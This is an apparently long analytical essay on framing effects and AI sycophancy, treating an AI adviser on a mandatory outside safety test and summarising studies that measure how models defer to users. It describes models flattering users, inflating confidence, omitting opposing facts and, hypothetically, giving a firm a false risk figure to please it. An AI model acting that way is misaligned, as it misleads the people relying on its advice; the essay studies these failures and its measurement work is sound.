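Sher and McKenzie call this kind of signal an implicit recommendation. Even a comparison can contain one. *Speakers' choice of frame in binary choice* points out that "A is cheaper than B" is a recommendation for A, and "B is more expensive than A" is a recommendation against B.

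Public policies can give the same kind of signal through their defaults, which determine what happens to people who do nothing. In 2006 McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein proposed that people often stay with a default because they take it as advice. *People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options*, a preregistered study with 602 participants in the United States, replicated three of their experiments. People who were more willing to donate their organs were more likely to think that others should donate too and that registration should be the default. Other participants inferred from the default for organ donation or a retirement plan whether the policymakers would enrol and whether they thought other people should.

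The replication added a condition in which the policymakers set no default. Participants still drew conclusions about the policymakers' attitudes, so leaving the default out did not make the choice neutral. Having no default seemed closer to a default of not enrolling than to a default of enrolling, which suggests that automatic enrolment is the clearer signal.

A question can signal an opinion in the same way. An aide who asks whether developers should be able to opt out of the outside safety test treats testing as normal, while one who asks whether they should be able to opt in treats it as exceptional. Many firms will do nothing, so these are different policies, and the adviser may answer the two questions differently for that reason alone. The adviser can also infer which policy each aide probably prefers, but that preference deserves no more weight than if the aide had stated it openly.

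### Do inferences cause the effect?

People could draw sensible inferences from wording, yet have another reason for choosing differently when the wording changes. According to a common alternative explanation described by Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), people rate ground beef higher when it is called "75% lean" than when it is called "25% fat" because "lean" has more positive associations. Someone who responds this way might reach the right answer when the wording is informative, but only by luck.

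The best evidence that inferences cause the effect comes from two basketball experiments by Leong and others (2017), summarised by McKenzie and colleagues. Participants who read that a player "made 40% of shots" thought him more valuable than participants who read that he "missed 60% of shots". A separate group estimated how often a typical player scores, and gave lower estimates after reading "made" than after reading "missed". A final group read both percentages for the player, along with an estimate by someone in the estimating group. They valued the player more if that estimate came from someone who had read "made", so the inference was enough to produce the effect without one-sided wording.

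In the other experiment, people who knew a lot about basketball were much less affected by the wording, presumably because they already knew what typical players score. But the wording of a question about a medical treatment affected them as much as it did everyone else. Pleasant associations don't easily explain this pattern, since a basketball fan should still find "made" more pleasant than "missed".

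If people use wording as information, they should pay less attention to it when it is uninformative or when they don't trust the speaker. Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025), in *From preference shifts to information leaks*, tested both predictions in six preregistered experiments with 1,211 participants, using frames such as "90% chance of winning" and "10% chance of losing". In some conditions the speaker seemed less free to choose the wording, and in others the speaker was a competitor instead of a partner. Competition consistently reduced the framing effect, but limiting the speaker's apparent freedom reduced it only occasionally, mostly when the same people saw both frames.

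The result with competitors supports the leakage account, because a competitor's hint is worth little. The other result is harder to reconcile with it, because a speaker who cannot choose the wording reveals nothing by it, and so the effect should have shrunk every time. Perhaps the participants did not think through what the restriction meant, or perhaps part of the effect never depended on information. Either way, uninformative wording influenced them.

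Many people nevertheless think that attention to wording is sensible. McKenzie and colleagues asked participants about a patient whose doctor could say either that a treatment cures 80% of patients or that 20% remain sick. A pie chart made it obvious that the two statements were equivalent. Just over half of the participants thought it was in the patient's best interest to be influenced by the doctor's choice of wording, and arguments for and against had no significant effect on this opinion. The result counts against the idea that everyone accepts description invariance after a moment's thought, although a majority can be wrong about rationality.

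### Why the disease problem is harder to defend

Someone who defends a changed recommendation as a response to leaked information has to establish two things, which McKenzie and colleagues set out clearly:

1. Some background fact leads speakers to choose one frame over the other.
2. The same fact justifies the listener's different response.

The labs example meets both conditions if the numbers are right. Worse compliance leads officials to write "did not", and it is also a reason for fines. Showing that speakers have habits is not enough. If officials wrote "did not" mainly on Mondays, the wording would reveal the day of the week, which has no bearing on fines.

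According to McKenzie and colleagues, nobody has established either condition for risky choices such as the disease problem. A positive description of one research team is a point in that team's favour, but the wording about lives saved applies to both programmes, so it does not obviously favour the sure one. A defender would have to show that people who describe both options by the lives saved tend to know something that makes the sure option better.

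In preliminary studies, Sher and McKenzie gave participants complete descriptions of both programmes, including the survivors and the deaths, and asked which they preferred. Participants then described the programmes to a committee, choosing the wording for each separately. The sure option was described in terms of lives saved by 81% of those who preferred it and 48% of those who preferred the gamble. A committee member who initially thought both preferences equally likely could therefore put the chance that the speaker favoured the sure option at 63% if its description used "saved" and 27% if it used "die".

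That is considerable leakage, but not in the situation that needs explaining. Whatever they preferred, participants tended to describe the gamble by both possible results, as a one-third chance that 600 people are saved and a two-thirds chance that 600 die. They did not spontaneously use the disease problem's wording, which describes both programmes in the same frame. In another experiment, participants had to use one frame for both, and more of them chose "saved" when trying to persuade someone to take the sure option than when arguing for the gamble. But they may have been predicting how listeners would react. If speakers choose "saved" only because it makes people take the sure option, their wording gives listeners no reason to take that option.

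It is also doubtful that the speaker's preference should matter here. A doctor may know about other treatments, and an official may know last year's figures. But readers of the disease problem are told to treat the stated figures as exact scientific estimates, so the speaker has no obvious further knowledge of the programmes. The wording probably reveals the speaker's attitude to risk, which the listener need not share.

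Sher and McKenzie said they did not know whether leakage matters in risky choices. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) take a more general view in their review of the field, treating framing effects as a sensible response to messages that communicate different information. That view is well supported for descriptions of a single thing, such as a team or a treatment, but it is still a hypothesis for choices like the disease problem.

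### When the evaluator chooses the wording

In a typical framing test, the evaluator sends the model both versions of every question, so the version used in a given trial is unrelated to whether compliance is better than usual. The model isn't told this. It receives a message that looks as though an official wrote it, and it may have picked up officials' habits from the human writing it was trained on.

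A model that estimates a 64% chance after one wording and a 33% chance after the other may be reasoning correctly from the information it has. Suspecting a test would make little difference. If the model thought that one message in ten came from an evaluator who had tossed a coin, its estimates would be 62% and 35%. Even if it thought that half of the messages did, they would be 57% and 42%.

Funder (1987), in *Errors and Mistakes*, introduced a distinction that applies here. An error is a judgement in the laboratory that departs from the experimenter's model of how people should judge, while a mistake is an incorrect judgement in the real world. Visual illusions are often errors without being mistakes. When two equal lines lie between converging lines that look like railway tracks, the upper one appears longer. This is wrong on paper, but in a real landscape an object near the horizon that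 takes up as much of the visual field as a nearby object is larger, so seeing the upper one as larger is usually correct.

If a model recommends fines only after the negative wording, an evaluator who assumes that wording is uninformative will count the response as an error. With real officials, the same response might be correct. McKenzie and colleagues go further and deny that such responses are errors, because people learn from conversations in which the choice of words is informative. The disagreement is about whether to judge the response by the evaluator's information or the adviser's. An adviser can use only its own information, so the test alone does not show that the change in its recommendation was spurious.

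It also doesn't show that the change was legitimate. Real officials might choose between the two wordings for reasons unrelated to compliance, in which case the model's error in the test would also be an error in real use. To settle this, an evaluator would need the kind of research on speakers that *Framing Effects*, an encyclopedia entry by Sher and McKenzie, calls for. For example, the evaluator could collect officials' messages about compliance and check whether the negatively worded ones come from years with worse figures. This is much easier than finding out what a rejected policy would have achieved.

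Another possible remedy is to tell the model that a coin toss decided how the message would describe the figures. The model and the evaluator then have the same information, both chances should be 50%, and leakage can no longer justify a difference. This is fair to the model, but it tests a different ability, which is ignoring a cue when told that it was chosen at random. Officials don't choose their wording at random, so a model that fails this test might still give them good advice, and one that passes might still overreact to their wording when no coin is mentioned.

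Experiments with people suggest that such a notice may not work as intended. Funder discusses a 1967 study by Jones and Harris in which participants read essays in favour of Fidel Castro. The participants knew that the writers had been assigned their position, but still tended to conclude that they supported Castro. Funder defends the participants by arguing that people normally pass on information because it is relevant, and here the experimenter had handed over an essay and asked for the writer's true attitude. A model could likewise take the remark about the coin as a hint that the wording matters after all.

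An evaluator can learn more by running the test both with and without the notice. If the notice removes most of the changes, the model was probably treating the wording as evidence, and the evaluator should check whether officials' habits justify this. If the changes remain, the model either was not responding to information or failed to use the notice, and the changes are spurious either way. Many changes remained when Zhang and colleagues told models to disregard the phrasing.

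A less artificial method is to state the missing fact. If the message adds that 25 of the 50 labs report on time in a typical year, the model no longer has to infer from the wording whether compliance is better than usual, just as the basketball experts did not have to guess what a typical player scores. The words "did not" could still reveal that the official is unhappy with the labs, but this should affect the advice only if the unhappiness reflects something the model doesn't already know.

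## When the asker's opinion is evidence and when it is pressure

Askers often state an opinion outright. An aide might write, "I think the safety test would delay most releases by at least six months. Should we require it?" People are somewhat more likely to assert something when it is true, so the adviser should now consider a long delay more likely. That shift is sycophantic only if it is larger than the aide's opinion warrants.

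### How far an opinion should move the adviser

Suppose the adviser initially sees a 40% chance that the test would cause such delays. Suppose also that aides assert this claim 60% of the time if it is true and 40% of the time if it is false. In 1,000 comparable cases, the claim would be true in 400, and the aide would assert it in 240 of those. It would be false in the other 600, and the aide would assert it in 240 of those too. An adviser who hears the assertion should therefore move from 40% to 50%. As with the late reports, the calculation is simplest in odds:

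odds after = odds before × P(asker asserts it | true) / P(asker asserts it | false).

Here the odds start at 2 to 3, and multiplying them by 60/40 gives 1 to 1, or 50%. An adviser that moves to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, has overreacted. Moving that far would be right only if aides were six times as likely to assert the claim when it is true as when it is false. An adviser that stays at 40% is also wrong, because it has ignored evidence.

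An adviser can also be sycophantic without changing its recommendation. If the test is worthwhile unless a long delay is more than 60% likely, raising the estimate from 40% to 59% is excessive but leaves the advice the same.

Now suppose the aide repeats the claim more forcefully. Someone who has said a thing once will probably say it again whether or not it is true, so the repetition adds pressure but almost no evidence. An adviser that counted each repetition as a fresh opinion would raise its confidence in the claim from 50% to 60%, 69%, 77% and then 84%.

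The same opinion should move an unsure adviser further than a confident one. The aide's assertion raises a 40% estimate by ten points, but a 2% estimate by one. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured how sure seven models were by asking each question 50 or 100 times, then had a user suggest a randomly chosen wrong answer. On economics questions, GPT-5.4 switched to the suggestion in 5.5% of cases where its repeated answers had all agreed and 21.9% of cases where they had varied. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rates were 7% and 77%. Guo and colleagues count a switch as pure sycophancy only if the model had been certain of its answer. This is probably too generous to the models, since an unsure adviser can overreact too, but they are right that a raw switching rate includes switches caused by doubt as well as by sycophancy.

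Giving askers' opinions too much weight harms them because they may count those opinions twice. An aide who hears "80%" may take it as independent confirmation, although much of that confidence came from the aide's own opinion. Batista and Griffiths (2026) prove in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that even a perfect Bayesian reasoner can make this mistake. If a chatbot picks examples to fit the user's hypothesis and the user does not know this, the user grows more certain without getting closer to the truth. In their experiment, 557 people tried to guess the rule behind sequences of numbers. Only 5.9% of those helped by an ordinary chatbot found it, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random sequences that obeyed the rule.

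Sycophantic advice can still be better than none. In Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), 1,500 participants made choices in 30 settings. The AI model disproportionately offered reasons for the choice they initially leaned toward, yet on average its advice moved them away from it. Making the model more sycophantic weakened this effect.

### Comparing the asker with a stranger

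In practice, nobody knows how often askers assert true and false claims. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, proposed a way to measure sycophancy without an answer key, and later revised it. The name stands for Bayesian Assessment of Sycophancy in LLMs (large language models). They had models estimate the probability of an outcome X, such as a discussion between Wikipedia editors ending in a personal attack, in light of some evidence E. Other questions concerned whether an action was moral or socially acceptable. Each question came in three versions:

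- **No opinion:** the prompt gives E as a fact and asks how likely X is.
- **Third party:** someone with a common first name believes X because of E.
- **User:** "I believe" X because of E.

Atwell and colleagues also asked each model how likely X was before it learned of E, and how likely E would be if X were true and if X were false. From these three answers they computed what the model should believe after learning of E:

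P\*(X | E) = P(E | X) P(X) / [P(E | X) P(X) + P(E | not X) P(not X)].

For example, a model might estimate a 30% chance of a personal attack, and estimate that E occurs in 60% of discussions that end in one and 20% of those that don't. Given E, it should answer 0.18/(0.18 + 0.14), or 56%. This calculation only tests whether the model's answers are consistent with each other, so answers that pass could still be wrong.

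There are two metrics. The descriptive metric is the change in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) between two versions of the question. The normative metric is the change in error, where error is the typical gap between the model's stated probability and the computed one. When models gave a single direct estimate, the results were:

| Model | Shift from no opinion to third party | Further shift from third party to user | Change in error from no opinion to user |
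|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | +0.004 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | −0.012 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 | +0.016 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | −0.032 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | +0.037 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | +0.059 |

All six models gave the user's opinion significantly more weight than the third party's, but the size of the difference varied widely. A shift of 0.07 would move a model from 50% to 52%, while a shift of 1.16 would move it to 76%. All of these models are small or old by late-2026 standards, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

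The user's opinion significantly increased the overall error only in the two Llama models. Error rose when a model's initial estimate of the likelihood of X was too high and fell when it was too low. This pattern, which Atwell and colleagues present as a finding, is mostly arithmetic, since raising an estimate that is already too high makes it worse. But they are right that a model that improves this way does so by luck.

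The third-party and user versions make the better comparison because they differ only in who holds the opinion. The no-opinion version states E as a fact, while the third-party version mentions it only as somebody's reason, so a model could reasonably give it less weight. This may be why the Llama models moved slightly away from the third party's opinion.

Even comparing the weight a model gives to a user's opinion with the weight it gives to a third party's can mislead. When Atwell and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B to give answers consistent with its own probabilities, the extra weight it gave to the user fell from 1.16 to 0.12. But its shift towards the third party rose from −0.04 to 0.66, so the gap narrowed mostly because the model deferred more to third parties.

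### Askers who know more than a stranger

Measuring sycophancy by how much an adviser's answer changes when an opinion comes from the user rather than a third party assumes that the user's opinion should count no more than a stranger's. That assumption fails when the user is an official with inside knowledge. Suppose a user who predicts long delays runs the only laboratory that can perform the safety test, and would predict them 90% of the time if they were coming and 10% of the time if they were not. An adviser who had put the chance of long delays at 40% should raise it to 86%, so an answer of 80% would be too low. If the user were instead a lobbyist who would predict delays whether or not they were likely, the adviser should stay at 40%.

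The assumption is more reasonable for the prompts Atwell and colleagues used, because the users gave no credentials. But someone who asks about a discussion may still know more about it than a stranger called Emma. The third party is also an imperfect control because, as Atwell and colleagues point out, a user who mentions only one outside opinion may be hinting at agreement with it.

The normative metric makes the stronger assumption that the opinion has no value as evidence. The computed probability accounts for E but not for the fact that someone believes X. By this standard, the adviser in the delays example should have stayed at 40%, and the correct move to 50% would count as a ten-point error.

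An evaluator could fix this by also asking the model how likely this person would be, given E, to believe X if X were true and if X were false. The ratio of the two answers is the weight the opinion deserves. Conditioning on E prevents double counting, since E is the person's stated reason and the model has already taken it into account. But a sycophantic model might also overrate the asker's reliability, so the evaluator would need an outside check on these answers. A simpler fix is to give both people the same credentials and compare the model's responses to "I inspect AI systems, and I think..." and "Emma inspects AI systems, and she thinks...".

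### Reliable sources and private answers

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that deference to users is largely part of a general tendency to revise answers when given new information. They gave Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6 multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly. Then they added a sentence endorsing a plausible wrong answer and varied who endorsed it.

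The models followed the false claim far more often when it came from a credible source, such as a textbook or several agreeing experts, than when it came from the user. They also followed a source more often if the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. When a user and a more credible source endorsed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's. But users still had more influence than an acquaintance without credentials, which agrees with the results of Atwell and colleagues.

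Following a false claim can be the right response. Suppose a question has ten options, and a model gives its own answer a 70% probability and another option 5%. A source that is right 90% of the time then picks that other option. If the source picks each wrong option equally often, the model should raise the other option's probability to 81%. If the source were right only 20% of the time, the model should raise it to 11%. An evaluator therefore has to judge the change by the information the model had, as Shapira and colleagues emphasise, and not by whether the new answer was correct.

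Models might also defer to users to please them. To test this, Shapira and colleagues told the models either that the user would see the answer and could respond, or that only a private grader would see it. The user's false opinion shifted the answers by a similar amount in both cases, and separate checks confirmed that the models understood who would see the answers.

This is evidence against the idea that models flatter whoever is watching. However, the prompts also specified that only factual correctness would affect the score, which may have removed much of the incentive to please. We also can't tell from this result where the habit came from, since training on human approval could have taught models to defer to users regardless of who sees the answer.

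### Why a low score can mean stubbornness

Shapira and colleagues then added questions that the models had initially got wrong, and had the user or the source suggest the correct answer. These questions made up half of the new test. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's suggestion 27% of the time. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%.

Measured only by the user's influence, Opus 5 is far less sycophantic than Sonnet 5. But even if every change it made for a credible source was a correction, it kept at least 46% of its wrong answers after such a source had given it the right one. Sonnet 5, by contrast, must have accepted at least 96% of the credible sources' false suggestions to reach 98% overall, and by the same reasoning at least 56% of the users' false suggestions. Accepting the sources' suggestions may be defensible, given how reliable they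 appeared, but accepting those of users with no stated expertise is hard to justify.

A similar problem affects the Pander Score. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), who applied this measure to 18 models and 349 factual claims in *Pander Score*, acknowledge that an unreasonably rigid model could do well on it. A score of 20 means that the model's expressed belief moves about a fifth as far as the user's, in log-odds. In ordinary conversation, Claude Fable 5 scored 1 and GLM-5.2 scored 28, the highest of the current flagship models.

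They chose claims on which users were unlikely to know anything the model didn't, so a score near zero is a sensible target for their test, though not for every situation. If the aide who predicted delays sounded 80% sure, the warranted move from 40% to 50% would correspond to a score of about 29.

Attempts to reduce sycophancy can produce this kind of rigidity. When Shapira and colleagues gave models instructions that warned only about deferring to the user, the models also became less responsive to credible sources. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) found the same trade-off when they trained small models to resist pressure. On one fact-checking task, the training made Llama 3.1 8B less likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objected without evidence, by 33 percentage points, but also less likely to correct a wrong answer after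 reading genuine evidence, by about 50 points.

Deference to users and deference to reliable sources seem to depend on some of the same weights (trained parameters). Shapira and colleagues disabled 1,000 of the billions of weights in each of two small models, choosing ones that supported deference to users. This also made the models less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. When they selected weights using only examples of deference to sources, about a third were the same.

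But the overlap is only partial. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) identified separate patterns of internal activity for claims from a "verified source" and claims from a user. Suppressing the user pattern in Qwen3.5 lowered agreement with users' wrong claims by 42 points and with sources' wrong claims by only 11. This suggests that developers could reduce deference to users without making a model equally resistant to sources. The experiment tested only wrong claims, though, so it does not show whether the model would still accept useful corrections.

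### Advisers and debating partners

Models increasingly have information about users beyond their opinions. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) gave nine models invented user profiles that included age, education and personality traits. An AI judge then compared each reply with one written without a profile. If profiles made no difference, the judge would favour each kind of reply about half the time.

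When given user profiles, the models became more emotionally supportive and hedged more. The effect on substance depended on the task. The models challenged users more when giving personal advice, where the judge found the personalised reply more accepting of the user's view of the problem in only 27% of comparisons. In moral judgements, the figure was 51%, effectively no change. In debates, where the model had to defend a position, the personalised reply was more open to the user's position in 70% of comparisons.

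Kelley and Riedl conclude that personal information makes a model more independent as an adviser and more accommodating as a peer. The increased independence may be legitimate, because personal advice often depends on someone's circumstances and personality. The openness in debates is harder to defend, because the answer to a question like whether biofuels are sustainable, one of the topics debated, doesn't depend on the other person's age. Yet in a separate test with one model, age and similar demographic details were enough to make it more open, while the same amount of neutral text was not.

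The role-based explanation is less secure than the individual results. The personal-advice and debate tasks also differed in topic and in what the judge had to rate, so the role may not have caused the difference. Kelley and Riedl classify a task about helping users reach long-term goals as a peer setting, although it looks more like advice. A better test would keep the question fixed and change only whether the model's role is to advise or debate.

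They also ran ten-round debates between two copies of a model. Giving the defender a profile of its opponent did not make it significantly more likely to abandon its position. When the challenger also argued from invented personal experience, the odds of abandoning it were about 2.4 times as high as with generic arguments. This is not clearly sycophancy, because personal experience can be evidence and the defender could not tell that it was invented. If an official says a laboratory lost the results of the last three safety tests, a good adviser should take that seriously.

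### From factual questions to policy advice

The calculation about the aide's opinion also applies to the factual parts of policy advice, such as how long a safety test takes or how often it misses a dangerous model. It doesn't apply directly to a recommendation such as "We should require the test." That isn't simply true or false the way a forecast of delays is, because the right answer depends partly on what the asker wants to achieve.

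Suppose the test has a 2% chance of preventing a serious accident but is certain to cause a delay. The test is worthwhile if the accident would be more than 50 times as bad as the delay. An adviser who guesses that the aide considers the accident 40 times as bad should recommend against the test. If the aide then says that even one accident would be intolerable, the adviser can reasonably switch to recommending it. The aide has revealed an aim, and askers are the best authority on their own aims. But the aide has given no evidence about how likely accidents are, so the adviser should keep the 2% estimate.

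An opinion about the policy itself is more ambiguous. An aide who says "I think we should require the test" may care a great deal about accidents, or may wrongly believe that the test has a 20% chance of preventing one. An adviser that always assumes the aide cares about accidents will find a reason to agree with everyone. It would be better to ask why the aide favors the test, or to give a conditional answer, such as "require the test if an accident would be more than 50 times as bad as the delay." An evaluator can check whether the adviser is bending its estimates by asking for the probabilities separately from the recommendation. If the adviser's 2% estimate that the test would prevent an accident rises when the aide states an opinion, the aide's aims cannot justify the increase.

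Requests can also reveal aims. Botas and colleagues give the example of someone who wants talking points for a debate in favour of school uniforms. This person needs a one-sided list, so writing one isn't sycophantic. But a doctor who requests a report supporting a patient's discharge, wrongly assuming that the symptoms are harmless, needs a correction. All 18 models deferred more on instructions like the doctor's, where accuracy mattered, than in conversation, and Claude Fable 5's score rose from 1 to 19. Policy work carries a similar risk, because staff often ask for a memo defending a position instead of asking whether the position is right.

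In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to policy advice. They had 13 models comment on short news items about 450 US policy questions. Some prompts included a user's opinion, and others described the user's political group. The models that reacted most to group labels tended to react least to stated opinions. Kimi K2.5 moved strongly towards the presumed views of the user's group but slightly away from opinions that users stated, so a test that used only stated opinions would miss its sensitivity to group labels.

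Stated opinions also made the replies more one-sided. The share of replies that treated one position as the only defensible one rose from 18% to 38%, and the share that left out one side's facts or arguments rose from 9% to 28%. A user's aims might justify a different conclusion, but they rarely justify omitting the other side's facts. An aide who wants to require the safety test still needs to know that the only laboratory that can run it has a two-year queue.

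## Why a regulator and a developer may get different advice

A regulator asks an adviser whether to require the outside safety test for AI models, and the adviser says yes. An hour later, the head of an AI firm asks the same adviser whether to take the test voluntarily, and the adviser says no. The adviser may just be telling both of them what they want to hear. But both answers can also follow from the same beliefs about the test, because a regulator and a firm have different decision problems. Role-dependent advice is advice that differs because the askers hold different positions. Whether it is legitimate depends on which part of the recommendation varies:

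| Part of the recommendation | May it vary with the asker's role? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Facts and probabilities** | No, if the event and the evidence are the same | How far the test reduces the risk of an incident |
| **Options** | Yes | A regulator can require the test, while a firm can only take it |
| **Reactions of others** | Only because different actions provoke different reactions | Firms have to obey a rule but can ignore a competitor's example |
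| **Aims** | Yes | A regulator answers for losses to the public, a firm's managers for losses to the firm |
| **Duties** | Yes | A regulator may have to consult the public before making a rule |

### The safety test in units of cost

Suppose that outside testing cuts the chance that a new AI model causes a serious incident from 2% to 1%. The costs for each model, in millions of dollars, might be:

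| Event | Cost to the public | Cost to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| **A serious incident** | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| **A delay because every firm has to test** | 40 | 5 |
| **A delay because only this firm tests** | at most 40 | 30 |

A delay hurts a firm most when it tests alone, since its customers can buy from competitors in the meantime.

Lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth 1% of 10,000, or 100, to the public and 1% of 1,000, or 10, to the firm. The regulator should therefore require the test, which saves the public 100 and costs it 40. A firm that considers only its own costs should not test alone, because it would gain 10 and lose 30. But it should support the rule, because it would then gain the same 10 and lose only 5.

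A firm can have reason to lobby for compulsory testing while declining to test, though this may look hypocritical. It would rather have every firm test than none, but it loses money if it goes first. The delay from testing would cost it 5 if its competitors followed its example and 30 if they didn't, so going first would pay only if the chance of their following were above 80%.

A firm's aims can also change the answer, even when it agrees with the selfish firm on every fact about the test. If its managers count harm to the public, they should test, because testing alone prevents an expected loss of 100 and costs 30. They should still test after adding the firm's own gain of 10 and a loss to the public of up to 40 from delay, since the benefits then total 110 and the losses and costs at most 70.

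Now suppose the adviser wants to please the firm, and tells it that an untested model has only a 0.4% chance of causing an incident, which testing would halve. On that estimate, testing would be worth 2 to the firm, less than the 5 it would lose under the rule, so the firm should oppose the rule. This change is spurious because the adviser told the regulator that the risk was 2%, and the risk doesn't depend on who asks.

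Testing costs 30, so the firm should not test alone, whether testing is worth 10 to it or 2. Even a test that removed the whole 2% risk would be worth only 20. An evaluator who asked only whether the firm should test alone would therefore miss the false figure.

The two clients can also need opposite advice when the figures are honest. If testing cut the risk by 0.45 percentage points, the rule would bring the public a benefit of 45 at a cost of 40, and each firm a benefit of 4.5 at a cost of 5. The adviser should then tell the regulator to adopt the rule and a selfish firm to oppose it.

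### Must estimates of fact stay the same?

An adviser should sometimes give a regulator and a firm different probabilities. The regulator is probably asking about the average new model, and the firm about its own. If this firm is unusually careful, 0.4% may be the right figure for its models, and a regulator who asks about this firm should get the same figure. The probability also depends on what the asker does, since an incident somewhere in the industry is less likely if every firm tests than if only one does.

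People asking for advice also bring different evidence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments on US federal AI policy, found that commenters differ significantly in the amount and type of evidence they submit. A firm may attach the results of its in-house tests, for example. The asker's role can itself be evidence. If firms with something to hide are more eager to avoid outside testing, a firm that asks how to avoid it is somewhat more likely to have a dangerous model. This should raise the adviser's estimate of the risk, whereas a flatterer would lower it.

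The rule that facts stay fixed therefore needs a narrower form. The adviser's estimate of

P(incident | action, evidence)

should be the same whoever asks, as long as the model, the action and the evidence are the same. The asker's role may affect the estimate only as part of the evidence.

AI models' forecasts sometimes vary with the viewpoint they are given, even though the outcome doesn't depend on who is forecasting it. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI model chose which of two business models was more likely to succeed for a startup, from the viewpoint of its founder, an investor or an environmental activist. The answers differed by 85 percentage points between founder and activist, and by 16 between founder and investor. However, the prompt gave the role to the AI model rather than to the person asking, so it may have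 been predicting what an activist would say. An activist may also define success differently.

An adviser can mislead without changing any estimate, by choosing which facts to mention. Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, had two AI models summarise 200 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court for different legal roles. Summaries for defence lawyers and other advocates contained fewer of the relevant facts than summaries for judges. Yet in criminal cases, summaries by one of the models, OpenAI's o1, averaged 670 words for defence lawyers and 380 for judges. Three annotators with Swiss legal training reviewed ten of the cases and judged that all of o1's summaries for defence lawyers favoured the defence, compared with fewer than 20% of its summaries for prosecutors.

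The prompts had asked for some of this by telling the model to act as a defence lawyer, collect arguments for the client and rebut the other side. A one-sided brief doesn't mislead the lawyer who ordered it. The evidence that the models picked facts to suit the client is also weak. In the automated scoring, summaries for defence lawyers included favourable facts at a rate only 1 to 4 percentage points higher than unfavourable ones, and the gap was slightly larger in summaries for no particular role. But a firm that asks whether to test its model is asking for advice rather than a brief, so it needs the facts that count against its own preference.

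### Reasons that come with a position

Philosophers call a reason agent-relative if it refers back to the person who has it. Parents have an agent-relative reason to feed their own children, while everyone has some agent-neutral reason to want children fed. The firm's reason to avoid losing 30 is agent-relative because other people have no comparable reason to protect that firm's profits.

Advice can differ by role even without agent-relative reasons. If the regulator and the firm both wanted the lowest total cost to everyone, the adviser would still tell the regulator to require the test and the firm to run it, because those are the actions open to them. Only the advice against testing unilaterally depends on letting the firm favour itself. Following that advice saves the firm 20 and leaves the public between 60 and 100 worse off.

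Advice may also differ because the people receiving it have different official duties. As Cho and colleagues explain, Swiss law requires prosecutors to consider evidence both for and against the accused, while defence lawyers have to emphasise whatever helps their client. Telling a defence lawyer to weigh the evidence evenly would therefore be bad advice. US regulators have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and consider them before making it final, a process that *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) studies across 44 agencies. Even if a US regulator is already convinced, the right advice may therefore be to propose the safety test and ask for comments on the delay, whereas a firm that is convinced can book the test immediately.

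People disagree more about whether an adviser may leave harm to others out of its advice to a firm. Lawyers and accountants mostly advise on their clients' interests and rely on the law to protect everyone else. This works best when the law makes firms pay for the damage they cause. If the firm had to cover the public's loss of 10,000 as well as its own 1,000, testing alone would be worth 110 to it and cost 30, so even an adviser who considered only the firm's interests would recommend the test. But in the example the regulator is still deciding whether to have a rule, so the adviser can't assume that the law already protects the public.

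The advice is also sensitive to a small amount of concern for others. Say the firm gives a public loss the fraction w of the weight it gives its own. Testing alone is then worth it if

10 + 100w > 30 + 40w,

which holds when w is above one third. If the firm's delay costs the public nothing, one fifth is enough. An adviser who never mentions the public has set w to zero without asking. It would be better to tell the firm that testing alone loses money, that it prevents a much larger expected loss to others, and that even moderate concern for them would justify it.

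An adviser can make the opposite mistake and decide for itself what the client should want. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had AI models vote on policies on behalf of 100 invented Americans. As a delegate, the model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how each outcome would affect the person's welfare and chose the better one. When the trustees gave most weight to long-term interests, their votes on contested policies moved towards the model's own opinion. For GPT-4o, agreement with that opinion rose from 63% to 83%. Averaged over the models, support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%.

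The trustees also agreed more with experts on questions with a clear expert consensus, so judging what is good for someone is not always a mistake. But a trustee-style adviser might tell the firm to test alone only because the model itself favours testing, and the regulator and the firm would then get matching advice for a bad reason.

### Advice for a firm that may not follow through

The calculations assume that a firm that takes the test also fixes the problems it finds. Suppose this firm probably won't. Its best option is still to take the test and fix the problems, its second best is not to test, and its worst is to take the test, ignore the results and advertise the model as tested.

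Philosophers discuss this kind of problem through the case of Professor Procrastinate, which Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter wrote about in 1986. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) gives a version in which a student asks the professor to review a paper. If she agreed and wrote the review, the student would get a first-rate job offer. If she declined, the student would ask someone else and get a second-rate offer. But if she agreed, she would freely put off the review and never write it, and the student would get no offer. Actualists, including Jackson and Pargetter, hold that she ought to decline because she would not actually write the review. Possibilists hold that she ought to agree because she could write it.

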